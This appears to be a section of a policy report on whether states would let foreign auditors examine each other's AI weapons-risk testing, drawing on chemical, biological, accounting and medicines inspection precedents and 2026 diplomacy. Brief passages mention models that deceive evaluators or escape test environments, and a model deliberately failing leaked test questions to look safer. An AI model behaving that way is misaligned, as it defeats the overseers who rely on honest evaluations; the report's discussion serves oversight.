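The United States accepted challenge inspections when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, however, Congress allowed the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security. The treaty gives members no such right, so a president who used this power would be acting legally under US law but would probably put the country in breach of the treaty.

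The law also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. Inspectors can still test samples on site or at a laboratory on American territory. But laboratories in other countries normally help make OPCW results credible, because several of them can analyse parts of the same sample independently of the host. Under a condition the Senate added, if the owner of a private facility does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

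States could easily adapt the American rule on samples to AI testing. State A might let State B's auditors read logs inside its institute but forbid them to take copies home, where State B's specialists could study them for weeks. State A could reduce this disadvantage by admitting those specialists along with the general auditors.

Through 2024, no state had requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how one would go at a secret site. The OPCW and its members have rehearsed them, which shows that the procedures can work when the host cooperates, but not what a government with something to hide would do.

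Several risks may explain the lack of requests. A state that accuses another may have to reveal its intelligence, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. The right could deter cheating even if it is never used, but there is no good way to measure that. For AI, the record suggests that State B should not make its confidence in State A depend on a dramatic accusation. Routine inspections, like the PCAOB's, give both sides practice and make a visit less insulting.

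### Biological laboratories

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but did not create an inspectorate. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Soviet institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large weapons programme hidden behind civilian research. American and British officials pressed Moscow for access, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Soviet sites. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December.

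David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the Soviet visits, described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At an institute in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that test chambers built for explosions were for agricultural projects and that milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors could not force anyone to give a better answer, but the contradictions were informative, and inspectors who had only read documents would not have heard them.

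Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and that September the three governments made a joint statement with much broader promises. Visitors could go to non-military biological sites at any time, with unrestricted access. They could take samples, interview staff, and make audio and video recordings, provided they respected commercial secrets. Visits to Russia would come first, then comparable visits to the United States and Britain, and the governments would then work out rules for military sites.

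American and British teams visited more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. In return, Russian experts visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The process then stalled. The governments never settled the rules for military sites, and Russia's main military biological institutes, where the remaining doubts were greatest, stayed closed to foreign visitors.

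Reciprocity had helped open the civilian laboratories, but it also gave each side a reason to hesitate, because any right a side demanded would also apply to its own sites. The United States faced this problem again in negotiations on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 its negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, arguing that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

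Both objections can be true in biology, where a visit can miss a weapons programme and still reveal secrets. A small team can make a dangerous agent in ordinary equipment and clean up before inspectors arrive, while an inspector visiting a drug plant may learn a valuable production method in an afternoon. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would still make cheating harder and riskier. The negotiations collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspection system. AI testing raises some of the same problems, because a deleted run may leave no trace and one page of a test set may contain useful weapons knowledge.

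Some governments have since voluntarily invited foreign experts to visit, in what they call peer review. France held a pilot exercise in 2013, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg organised another in 2015. In 2016 Germany opened the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, where its armed forces study defences against biological agents, to visiting experts. The military laboratory's participation is notable because the talks of the 1990s had failed over military sites. But Germany volunteered the site and was under no particular suspicion.

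A voluntary visit may not persuade the state that has doubts. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to a laboratory that Russia had accused of weapons work, but Russia declined to come. The visit could reassure countries with an open mind, but Russia could still say that Georgia had prepared the site. State A could expect a similar result if it offered guided tours of its AI institute but controlled the date, the guests and the records.

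### How certifiers of secure products assess each other

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products, such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer hires an approved laboratory to evaluate its product. A national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. More than 30 countries belong to an arrangement for recognizing these certificates.

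The certification bodies are often part of a country's security establishment, but they let foreign counterparts examine them. In the United States, the National Security Agency, which also intercepts foreign communications, runs the scheme. A country that wants to issue recognised certificates must first let experts from other members review its procedures and follow a real certification. Members repeat the assessment about every five years. As in the OECD's system, the visitors mainly judge the overseer and do not retest the product.

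Visitors can do this without seeing classified systems because the products they follow through certification are commercial. The arrangement also lets a member decline to recognise a certificate for a product it would use to protect classified information. For example, an American agency might rely on a German certificate when buying a firewall for its public website, but require separate American approval before installing the same firewall on a secret network.

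Members have also limited how much of each other's testing they take on trust, accepting more where the group was smaller or had agreed on exactly what to test. The standard has seven levels of assurance, and members used to recognise certificates up to the fourth. Since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to the second, unless the product meets detailed requirements that several countries wrote together. A smaller group of European states continued to accept each other's work at higher levels.

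The Common Criteria arrangement is the precedent whose institutions are most like those in AI testing, since private laboratories, government overseers and security agencies all take part. Under the same exception, State B could accept State A's finding for a model's public release but run its own tests before its defence ministry used the model. But a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities may rely on classified knowledge, which would make it more like the material the arrangement leaves out than the firewalls it covers.

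### Comparing the terms of access

| Case | Host's reason to admit visitors | Reciprocity | Protection for secrets | What stayed closed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese audit firms | Its companies could lose their American listings | China says the rights apply both ways | "View only" reading, with Chinese officials handling the transfers | Material that companies may have kept from their accountants |
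| Chemical challenge inspections | A treaty duty, and the suspicion a refusal would cause | Every member can request one and receive one | Managed access | How a host with something to hide would behave |
| Biological visits of the 1990s | Diplomatic pressure on Moscow | Visits in both directions | Limits to protect commercial secrets | Military sites in Russia |
| Voluntary biological peer review | The host's reputation | None required | The host chooses the site and the programme | Anything the host does not offer |
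| Common Criteria | Other members accept its certificates | Certifiers assess one another | Members keep classified uses outside the arrangement | Systems that protect classified information |

What the host stood to lose by refusing seems to explain the depth of access better than the strength of the written promise. The 1992 statement provided for unrestricted access and recordings, but Russia faced few consequences when the visits stopped. The PCAOB was promised narrower access, in a text that the two governments interpreted differently, yet it obtained thousands of pages because a known penalty would take effect on a set date. The cases differ in many other ways, and bookkeeping is less sensitive than weapons, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty.

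Reciprocity has been most useful where both sides wanted the same thing. Certification bodies all want other countries to accept their certificates, so each is willing to be assessed in return. In the biological talks, each side mainly wanted to inspect the other, and the exchange broke down when it reached the sites they cared about most.

Some methods of protecting secrets also transfer to AI less well than others. Managed access depends on the secret being separate from what the inspector needs to check. A host can cover an aircraft and still let inspectors check the hangar for nerve agent, because the aircraft's design is irrelevant to that check. The treaty protects only information unrelated to chemical weapons. An auditor of a weapons-risk test for AI often has to judge the secret test questions themselves, because easy or irrelevant questions would wrongly clear a dangerous model.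 If State A covered the questions, State B could not tell whether they were hard enough.

"View only" reading suits that problem better. A few cleared specialists from State B could read the questions in State A's building and judge their difficulty, but take no copies. State A would still have to trust them not to reveal what they remembered. It could reduce that risk by showing them only a random sample, as the chemical treaty allows with buildings, as long as State B's specialists drew the sample.

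## Would states admit foreign auditors to AI weapons-risk testing?

No government appears to have let another government's auditors examine its AI weapons-risk tests, or to have refused a formal request to do so. The best evidence comes from related disputes and agreements, especially between the United States and Britain, which suggest that a state might admit a close ally's security-cleared staff to part of the work but would keep a rival's auditors out. This is an inference, since none of the agreements so far includes an audit right.

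### What an auditor would see

A weapons-risk test often contains dangerous material by design, unlike a company's accounts, which might only happen to contain a state secret. The table lists five kinds of dangerous material that an auditor could see in State A's institute. The barriers in the table are American because the United States hosts most of the leading developers.

| Material | How it could enter a test | Main American barrier | What could lift the barrier |
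|---|---|---|---|
| Classified threat information | Officials base questions on what they know of another state's or group's weapons work | Classification rules | A security agreement with State B, and consent from the agency that supplied the information |
| Dangerous technical answers | The model writes out steps towards a weapon | Export controls, and nuclear secrecy law if the answer concerns nuclear weapons | An export licence or a nuclear cooperation agreement |
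| Software vulnerabilities | The model finds a flaw that nobody has repaired | Classification rules, or a promise of confidentiality to the software's maker | Waiting until the maker repairs the flaw |
| Unreleased models | The institute tests before the launch | The institute's contract with the developer, and possibly export controls | The developer's consent, and a licence if the law requires one |
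| Company secrets | The logs reveal how the safeguards work | The Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such material without legal authority | The developer's consent or a new law |

The FDA faced the same legal barrier to sharing company secrets with foreign regulators until Congress changed the law in 2012. CAISI would probably need a similar law, or the consent of each developer whose logs the auditors wanted to read.

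American officials may normally show classified information only to someone who has a security clearance, has signed a confidentiality agreement and needs the information for their work. Foreign nationals cannot ordinarily get an American clearance, so governments sign security agreements in which each relies on the other's vetting of its own staff, which is a kind of recognition arrangement. A British official with a British clearance can therefore read American secrets that the United States has decided to release to Britain, while a better-qualified biologist from a country without such an agreement cannot. If State A's institute had used a third country's intelligence to write its questions, it would usually also need that country's permission to share them.

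Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under the American "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. The controls cover some technology for producing dangerous pathogens and chemical agents. They generally exempt published information, so many test questions would probably be exempt. But a model might combine published facts into an unpublished procedure, so someone would have to check the logs for such answers before an auditor arrived. This barrier would affect private evaluators and developers most, because the US government has exceptions for some of its own transfers to allies.

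The government can also tighten access suddenly. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. A similar order during an audit would presumably stop the auditors from using the model themselves, even under supervision.

The strictest of these laws is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which protects a category of information called Restricted Data. This covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the material that fuels them. Information can belong to this category from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. A model's answer might therefore be Restricted Data even if neither the developer nor the tester had ever seen a classified document, although lawyers dispute how far the law applies to information that private parties create.

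The US Atomic Energy Act lets the United States share nuclear weapon designs only under a special agreement with an ally that has already made substantial progress on its own nuclear weapons. Britain has had such an agreement since 1958. Japan and Canada, which have no nuclear weapons, could not qualify. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed members to help other states acquire such weapons, so a joint audit with Japanese or Canadian members would almost certainly have to leave out the nuclear questions.

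Software vulnerabilities are sensitive for a shorter time. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports AI minister Kanishka Narayan's announcement in October that two British government pilots had used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Someone who read such a list before the flaws were fixed would know where to attack. Most of the list might be harmless a year later, so State A could delay the audit of its cyber tests instead of refusing it.

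Much of what State B wants to know falls outside all five categories. An auditor could check how many biologists the institute employs, how long they had for the test, which version of the model they used and who could change the report before its release, without reading any of the weapons questions. The legal barriers mostly apply to the part of the audit that would show whether the questions were hard enough.

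### The dispute over British access to American models

AISI has usually tested American models before release because their developers agreed to it. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment.

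A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) connected the request with these launches in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If the companies complied, AISI had already lost its chance to test those models before their public release.

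The official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's differing access to two other models. Earlier in September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Both cases could fit the policy if American testers had examined Astra first and then let OpenAI share it. No published account confirms that, and Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy.

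The reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 is also uncertain. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", while Bloomberg reported that the company had given AISI no explanation. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to the White House request. Without the date of the request, we cannot tell whether Anthropic was following it or had already decided to limit the model to American users.

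On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says representatives for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that Britain would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He did not say whether AISI would now receive Mythos 5.1.

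The dispute concerned foreign testing of American models. Britain had not asked to audit American testers, so the episode does not show how Washington would respond to such a request. Washington might find an audit easier to accept than foreign testing, because British officials could read CAISI's records without receiving the model. But it might object more strongly to an audit, because the records would show what the US government knows about weapons and where its tests are weak.

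The request would also have made Britain more dependent on American findings. AISI can normally test a model and form its own view. If the United States tests first and AISI gets the model only after the launch, or never, Britain is in State B's position and has more reason to ask how the Americans reached their conclusion. Since AISI's access depends on voluntary cooperation, the White House could interrupt it without cancelling any agreement. A written audit right would make such an interruption a breach, though it might not prevent it.

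### What allies have agreed to share

Britain and the United States already had an agreement on AI testing, a memorandum between their institutes, then called AI Safety Institutes, announced on 1 April 2024. TIME reported that the two bodies would develop a common approach using the same methods and underlying infrastructure. They would also look to exchange employees and share information about the capabilities and risks of models. All sharing had to follow "national laws and regulations, and contracts", so the memorandum did not remove the barriers in the table.

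Britain could learn a good deal about American testing from a staff exchange. A British tester who spent six months in the American institute would see how colleagues handled awkward results and whether they had enough time, things an auditor might miss in a week. But someone on secondment works for the host. They would normally have no right to choose which files to read and no duty to report faults to the British government, and the host could send them home. If they raised a serious problem, their own government might learn of it only informally.

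The memorandum also planned a joint test of a model that was already public. Later in 2024 the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, then published a joint report. Joint testing lets each institute compare results and notice what the other has missed. But neither institute was inspecting the other, and both needed the developer's consent. The memorandum did not prevent the dispute of September 2026, perhaps because it governed cooperation between the institutes, whereas the White House had made its request to the companies.

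The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which President Macron arranged, brought in more states. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine state signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc's early report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), listed only six states, without Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone, and a tenth company, Sakana AI. The French presidency (Élysée) published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

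The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of NAAIMES's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed.

The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, tools and the results of stress tests. They did not define "non-sensitive", so each state can presumably decide for itself. For a biological weapons test, State A might publish the conclusion but withhold the questions, the answers and the reasons for the grades. The standard format would help State B compare that conclusion with others, but not check it. The format would be more useful if it required details that are less sensitive, such as the model version and the hours spent testing it.

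The declaration also says that developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories accepted no duty to let one state examine another's evaluators. They promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help expose hidden misconduct like that alleged at the German laboratory LPT, but did not promise that a warning from State A's institute would reach the governments that rely on it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reported.

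A week later the United States joined nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the partners will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, which they take to include knowledge. Shared security rules could eventually help the partners trust each other's auditors. But the agreement aims to prevent leaks, and a cautious official could cite it as a reason to show foreigners less.

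### The United States and China

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under the current arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The two sides agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and the White House said they would meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

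On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American testers might learn from such an exchange how Chinese institutes say they work, but they could not check whether a particular Chinese test followed that description, because each side would choose what to present.

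Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government put that agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

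The two sides had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither appears to have published a result, and it is unclear whether it took place. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, and warnings still depended mostly on senior officials contacting each other directly.

Experts expected little more. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of September might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. If it is this hard to arrange warnings about accidents, an American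 visit to a Chinese weapons-risk test is presumably a long way off.

China's domestic rules would not give foreign auditors access either. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a generative AI service to the public. But current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 warns of models that deceive their evaluators or escape a test environment, and calls on developers to check safety during training. It is guidance, so it gives outsiders no enforceable right to enter a laboratory. If a Chinese evaluator has no such right, a foreign auditor is unlikely to get one without a separate agreement between governments.

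China let American inspectors read its accounting firms' papers in 2022, but only after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. No comparable penalty exists for refusing foreign audits of AI testing. The United States has less need to audit Chinese tests of models whose developers publish the weights (the trained numbers that make a model work), because American testers can download those models and run their own tests. They would still depend on Chinese findings for unreleased models and for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

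### Reasons to admit auditors, and reasons to refuse

The dispute between London and Washington suggests one reason for a state to admit auditors. A state that does not want ten foreign institutes to hold its unreleased models can let their auditors observe its own testing instead. The auditors would work in that state's building, and the model would stay there. But the logs of a biology test may be nearly as dangerous as the model. They contain many attempts at the same task, and expert graders have marked which ones succeeded, so a reader could skip the model's mistakes. Giving auditors "view only" access to a random sample of the logs would reduce that danger.

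Outside auditors would also make a reassuring finding more believable. State A may want its companies to sell models abroad, so other governments will wonder whether it tested those companies' models leniently. A finding by a critical foreign team that the test was sound would be better evidence than State A's own assurance. But a determined opponent can dismiss any audit, as Russia did with Georgia's laboratory. An audit would help State A most with governments that had doubts but were willing to change their minds.

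Security officials would probably object most to what auditors could learn from the test questions. A set of biological questions shows which routes to a weapon State A considers realistic and which it has overlooked. The questions also become less useful if they leak, because a developer could train its next model to refuse them or fail them on purpose, making the model look safer than it is. State A could show auditors questions it was about to retire, but they would then learn less about the test State B has to rely on now.

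State A may also worry about how State B would use a bad result. State B could cite a weak test to keep out State A's models when its real aim was to protect its own companies. This would particularly concern the United States, where CAISI has orders to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The 2017 medicines agreement offers a partial answer, since each side accepts the other's factual findings without accepting its conclusions. An AI agreement could likewise limit auditors to findings of fact and keep their report confidential between the two governments. State B could still act on what it learned, and would have little reason to send auditors if it couldn't.

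Developers might also object. Where testing is voluntary, a company that expects foreign officials to read its logs can give State A's institute less time or an earlier version of the model, and the audit would then weaken the test it was meant to check. Some companies may be becoming more open to outsiders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside laboratories with continuing access to the training process, according to The Indian Express. They would see far more than an auditor reading the records of a finished test. But a company that trusts independent specialists with its secrets may still refuse a foreign government.

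Both governments also have to consider who else will ask for access. If the United States admitted British auditors, the European Union could ask too, and a refusal would look like distrust. The United States could reply that it judges each partner separately, as the FDA did when it recognised EU countries one at a time. That reply would be more convincing if the United States had published its conditions before the first visit.

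### Who would do the auditing

An ally whose auditors hold security clearances could see the most. Britain and the United States already exchange classified information, including some nuclear weapons secrets. Their AI institutes have worked together, and Britain's AISI has enough specialists to question American methods. A first audit therefore seems most plausible between these two countries, although neither has publicly proposed one. They could begin by auditing staffing, records and editorial control, then let a few cleared specialists read a sample of the biological or cyber test questions.

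The same closeness would make the result less useful to other countries. British and American experts may share assumptions about which weapons are hard to build and so miss the same weakness. Britain also depends on American companies for models to test, as Narayan acknowledged, and might hesitate to publish a harsh report about the American institute. Kenya or Brazil, for example, would have to decide whether to trust the British auditors as well as the American testers.

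A joint team would spread that dependence. Auditors from four or five NAAIMES members could examine one institute and give all the members the same report, much as European inspectors do with medicines regulators. There appears to be no detailed public proposal for such a team in AI. Its main problem would be that the team could see only what every member was allowed to see, so one member without a security agreement could block everyone's access to classified material.

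The team could divide the work to get round this. All its members would examine the institute's staffing, methods and independence, but only two or three with the right clearances would read the secret questions. They would tell the others only whether the questions were hard enough and whether the grading was fair. The others would have to rely on their judgement, but could help choose them.

An international body is the most ambitious option, and researchers have worked it out in more detail. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies or models, by checking whether their laws and oversight met international standards. Member states would ban imports of goods embodying AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could also stop exporting specialised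 chips to them. The proposal draws partly on civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well each government supervises its airlines.

This design solves part of the secrecy problem, because inspectors who assess laws and regulators have less need to see the weapons questions used in tests. It also provides a penalty, which is missing when a government institute turns away State B's auditors. But it would work best where a national overseer supervised the evaluators, and few states have one. Unless the organisation also examined some of the tests, a state with good laws could pass even if its institute asked easy questions.

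In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a more intrusive body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect the most capable AI systems and require audits of them. The proposal was aimed at AI developers, so the agency's powers would have to explicitly cover government institutes before it could check their testing. It would also employ inspectors from many countries, and under current American law most of them could not read the test questions about nuclear weapons.

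An international body could be more acceptable to China than to the United States. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But supporting the UN in general is much easier than admitting its inspectors. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and in September he dismissed worldwide AI rules as a "globalist scheme". Other states could set up a body without the United States, but it would have no right to enter the American institute or the American companies whose models most of its members use.

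## What can a remote or document-only audit show?

A state that bars foreign auditors from its AI institute might still send them documents or show them records on a shared screen. Medicines and laboratory inspectors had to rely on such methods when the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them from travelling. They reported that they could check electronic records remotely but had more trouble judging people and premises. State B could learn a good deal from a remote audit about what State A's testers wrote down, but much less about what they left out.

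### Inspecting by video

The broadest account of this work is *Reflections on the regulatory experience of remote approaches to GCP and GMP* (2021), by ICMRA, an international coalition of medicines regulators. The ICMRA working group pooled experience with drug factories and clinical trials from authorities in 13 countries, the European Medicines Agency and the World Health Organization.

Inspectors toured sites by live video, interviewed staff in video calls and read records on screen. Some companies gave them a read-only login. Others were nervous about that and had an employee open the files at the inspector's direction. ICMRA found this acceptable if it did not harm the inspection, though it could be slow. Remote inspectors could not access some systems because those systems also held other clients' confidential data. State A's institute would have the same problem if one logging system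 held its tests of several developers' models.

Interviews were less effective by video. Inspectors could not fully read body language or notice when someone was nervous or evasive. Staff had more time to prepare their answers, which made it harder to tell whether they knew their own procedures. People off camera might also have been listening or influencing the replies. When a document arrived late, inspectors could not be sure where it came from or whether anyone had tampered with it.

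The difficulty varied by site. Sterile drug production needed close observation, and a camera's narrow view slowed even a check for damaged ceilings. Remote inspectors also missed smells and sounds. But ICMRA considered remote inspection generally suitable for the offices of importers that contract out all their activities. An AI institute is more like one of those offices than a sterile plant, because its staff work mainly on computers. The main loss would be in the interviews, and it could be serious, since the FDA investigator who uncovered forged records at a Chinese drug plant did so by questioning the staff.

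British inspectors have found serious problems remotely. MHRA's *GLP Consultative Committee Meeting Minutes* (2021) list two critical findings from remote laboratory inspections. In one case, a laboratory had used a test substance after its expiry date and had no supporting information on what the substance was. In the other, a study director had wrongly removed key information when amending a report. Both faults would leave traces in the records, so a remote inspector had a fair chance of finding them.

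*Conduct of remote inspections*, by the MHRA inspectors Wakelin-Smith and Vinter (2021), reports that many laboratory instruments were not connected to a network and that staff had to scan paper logbooks before inspectors could read them. However, the MHRA owned copies of some of the software that laboratories use to analyse their measurements, so its inspectors could examine a laboratory's data on their own computers. Similarly, if State A sent State B's auditors the model's raw answers, the auditors could grade the answers again instead of relying on State A's scores.

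ICMRA's working group did not expect remote inspections to replace visits entirely. Some of its members were interested in using them alone to answer a narrow question or to confirm that a company had corrected a fault. Others combined the two, for example by reviewing procedures remotely and then visiting to see the work. A few sent officials already based in the country to walk through a site with a camera while inspectors abroad told them where to point it. State B could try this with a security-cleared member of its embassy staff, if State A allowed the video link.

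The OECD reported that several member countries also inspected laboratories remotely during the pandemic, but it postponed its evaluations of the national overseers until inspectors could travel again. Its members may have been less willing to judge each other by video than to judge a laboratory that way. They may also have thought that an evaluation due every ten years could wait.

### Did remote inspectors find less?

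No regulator appears to have published a controlled comparison of remote and on-site inspections. The ICMRA paper reports inspectors' impressions but not how many faults they found by each method.

The closest comparison comes from a cancer hospital in Beijing that had clinical trial monitors work through a remote system in 2020. These monitors work for the company running the trial and check its records for errors. *Minimizing the Impact of the COVID-19 Epidemic on Oncology Clinical Trials* compares their findings for 1,318 participants with those of on-site monitors for 1,120 participants in the same period of 2019. The remote monitors logged 3,820 issues, or 2.9 per participant. They reported significantly fewer problems than the on-site monitors with original records, patients' consent, side effects and the drugs under test. The two methods gave similar results for case report forms (on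 which staff enter each patient's trial data), other medication and biological samples.

Remote monitors may have missed problems they could have found in the hospital's own files. But there may have been fewer problems of some kinds to find, because the trials and patients differed between the two years and the pandemic changed how the hospital ran its trials. The monitors were also not government inspectors, who might look for different things.

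Other studies do not fill the gap. In *Assessments of the quality systems of pharmaceutical distributors*, researchers audited four medicine distributors remotely. Two had earlier on-site audits, but the researchers could not compare the results because the auditors had used different data-collection tools. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* covers 2,836 FDA inspections of clinical trials and finds a broadly similar mix of outcomes before and during the pandemic. Because it compares periods, it does not show what a remote assessment would have found at the same site.

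The researchers who audited the distributors suggested a better design, in which different experts assess the same organisation and compare remote with on-site results. AI institutes could try this at modest cost. One team could audit a finished test from abroad and another could do so on the premises, with neither seeing the other's notes until both had reported. NAAIMES members could start with a test of a public model, which would raise fewer secrecy problems.

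### What a regulator can demand from a distance

The FDA kept its remote methods after the pandemic and issued final guidance on them, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments*, in June 2025. Under section 704(a)(4) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency can ask a plant for records "in advance of or in lieu of an inspection", and a drug plant must comply. Live video, teleconferences and screen sharing are voluntary, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Explains How It Is Embracing Remote Assessments Post-Pandemic*. The FDA's internal procedures of January 2025 cover both foreign and domestic sites.

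The FDA can therefore compel the less informative kind of remote assessment but has to ask for the more informative one. A company with something to hide could send records that look fine and decline the video call. The agency could still visit, and its 2024 draft guidance confirmed that remote assessments were not generally meant to replace inspections, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2024). Record requests have mostly been useful for covering more plants. Pink Sheet reported that the FDA had assessed more than 500 this way by September 2020.

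If State B required a weapons-risk test before a model went on sale, it could likewise demand the test records from the developer. But it could not compel State A's institute to send anything, and the developer might not have the institute's logs.

Documents can also be forged after they leave the evaluator. The MHRA warned British laboratories in 2021 that a foreign regulator had received fabricated study reports that appeared to come from a British laboratory. The forger had inserted data into copies of real reports. Even a thorough inspection of the laboratory would have found nothing wrong with its work. State B should therefore get the test report directly from State A's institute and compare it with any copy the developer has sent.

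PIC/S, the international inspectors' body, has had common terms for these methods since January 2025. Its *Guidance on Remote Assessments* (2025) distinguishes a fully interactive assessment, with live video throughout, from a partly interactive one, with occasional calls, and a "desktop assessment", which relies on documents alone. The terms are important for recognition arrangements because a regulator that agreed to accept a partner's inspections did so after studying how the partner normally worked, and the partner may since have replaced some visits with video calls. PIC/S wants inspection reports and certificates to state the method, and reports to list any areas the inspectors did not cover, so that whoever relies on them can decide how much weight to give them.

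PIC/S also lists factors that make a remote assessment riskier. The highest-risk category includes a last visit more than four years ago, obstructive staff, and a time difference of eight to 12 hours, which tires inspectors and may make records harder to trust. By these standards, the first foreign audit of an AI institute would be poorly suited to video, since no foreign auditor appears to have visited one. A London team auditing an evaluator in San Francisco would also normally face an eight-hour time difference. Remote audits would make more sense after a first visit, once State B's auditors knew the staff and systems.

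A document check can support a provisional decision. One of PIC/S's sample certificates is for a COVID-19 vaccine plant that the regulator had not visited. The regulator relied on another authority's inspection data and information from the manufacturer, and promised to visit once restrictions ended. State B could accept State A's finding on similar terms when a model was about to launch. But unlike the regulator, State B might be unable to reverse its decision later if the developer had released the model's files for anyone to download.

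### What AI developers disclose

Developers usually publish a model report, or system card, describing their safety tests of a new model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues argued that reports on chemical and biological tests often lack the information outsiders need to judge the quality of the tests. They proposed a standard with 28 criteria in six categories: the threat the test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared that performance with, and how they interpreted the result. They also wrote examples of good reporting. Developers can use the standard as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to find gaps in a report.

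Suppose State A reports that a model answered 60 per cent of its biology questions correctly. Without a human comparison, State B cannot tell whether an ordinary student would have scored 30 per cent or 80. A report that met the standard would include a comparison or explain why it did not. With a comparison, State B would know whether to worry about the score, but it would still have to trust State A to report the results honestly.

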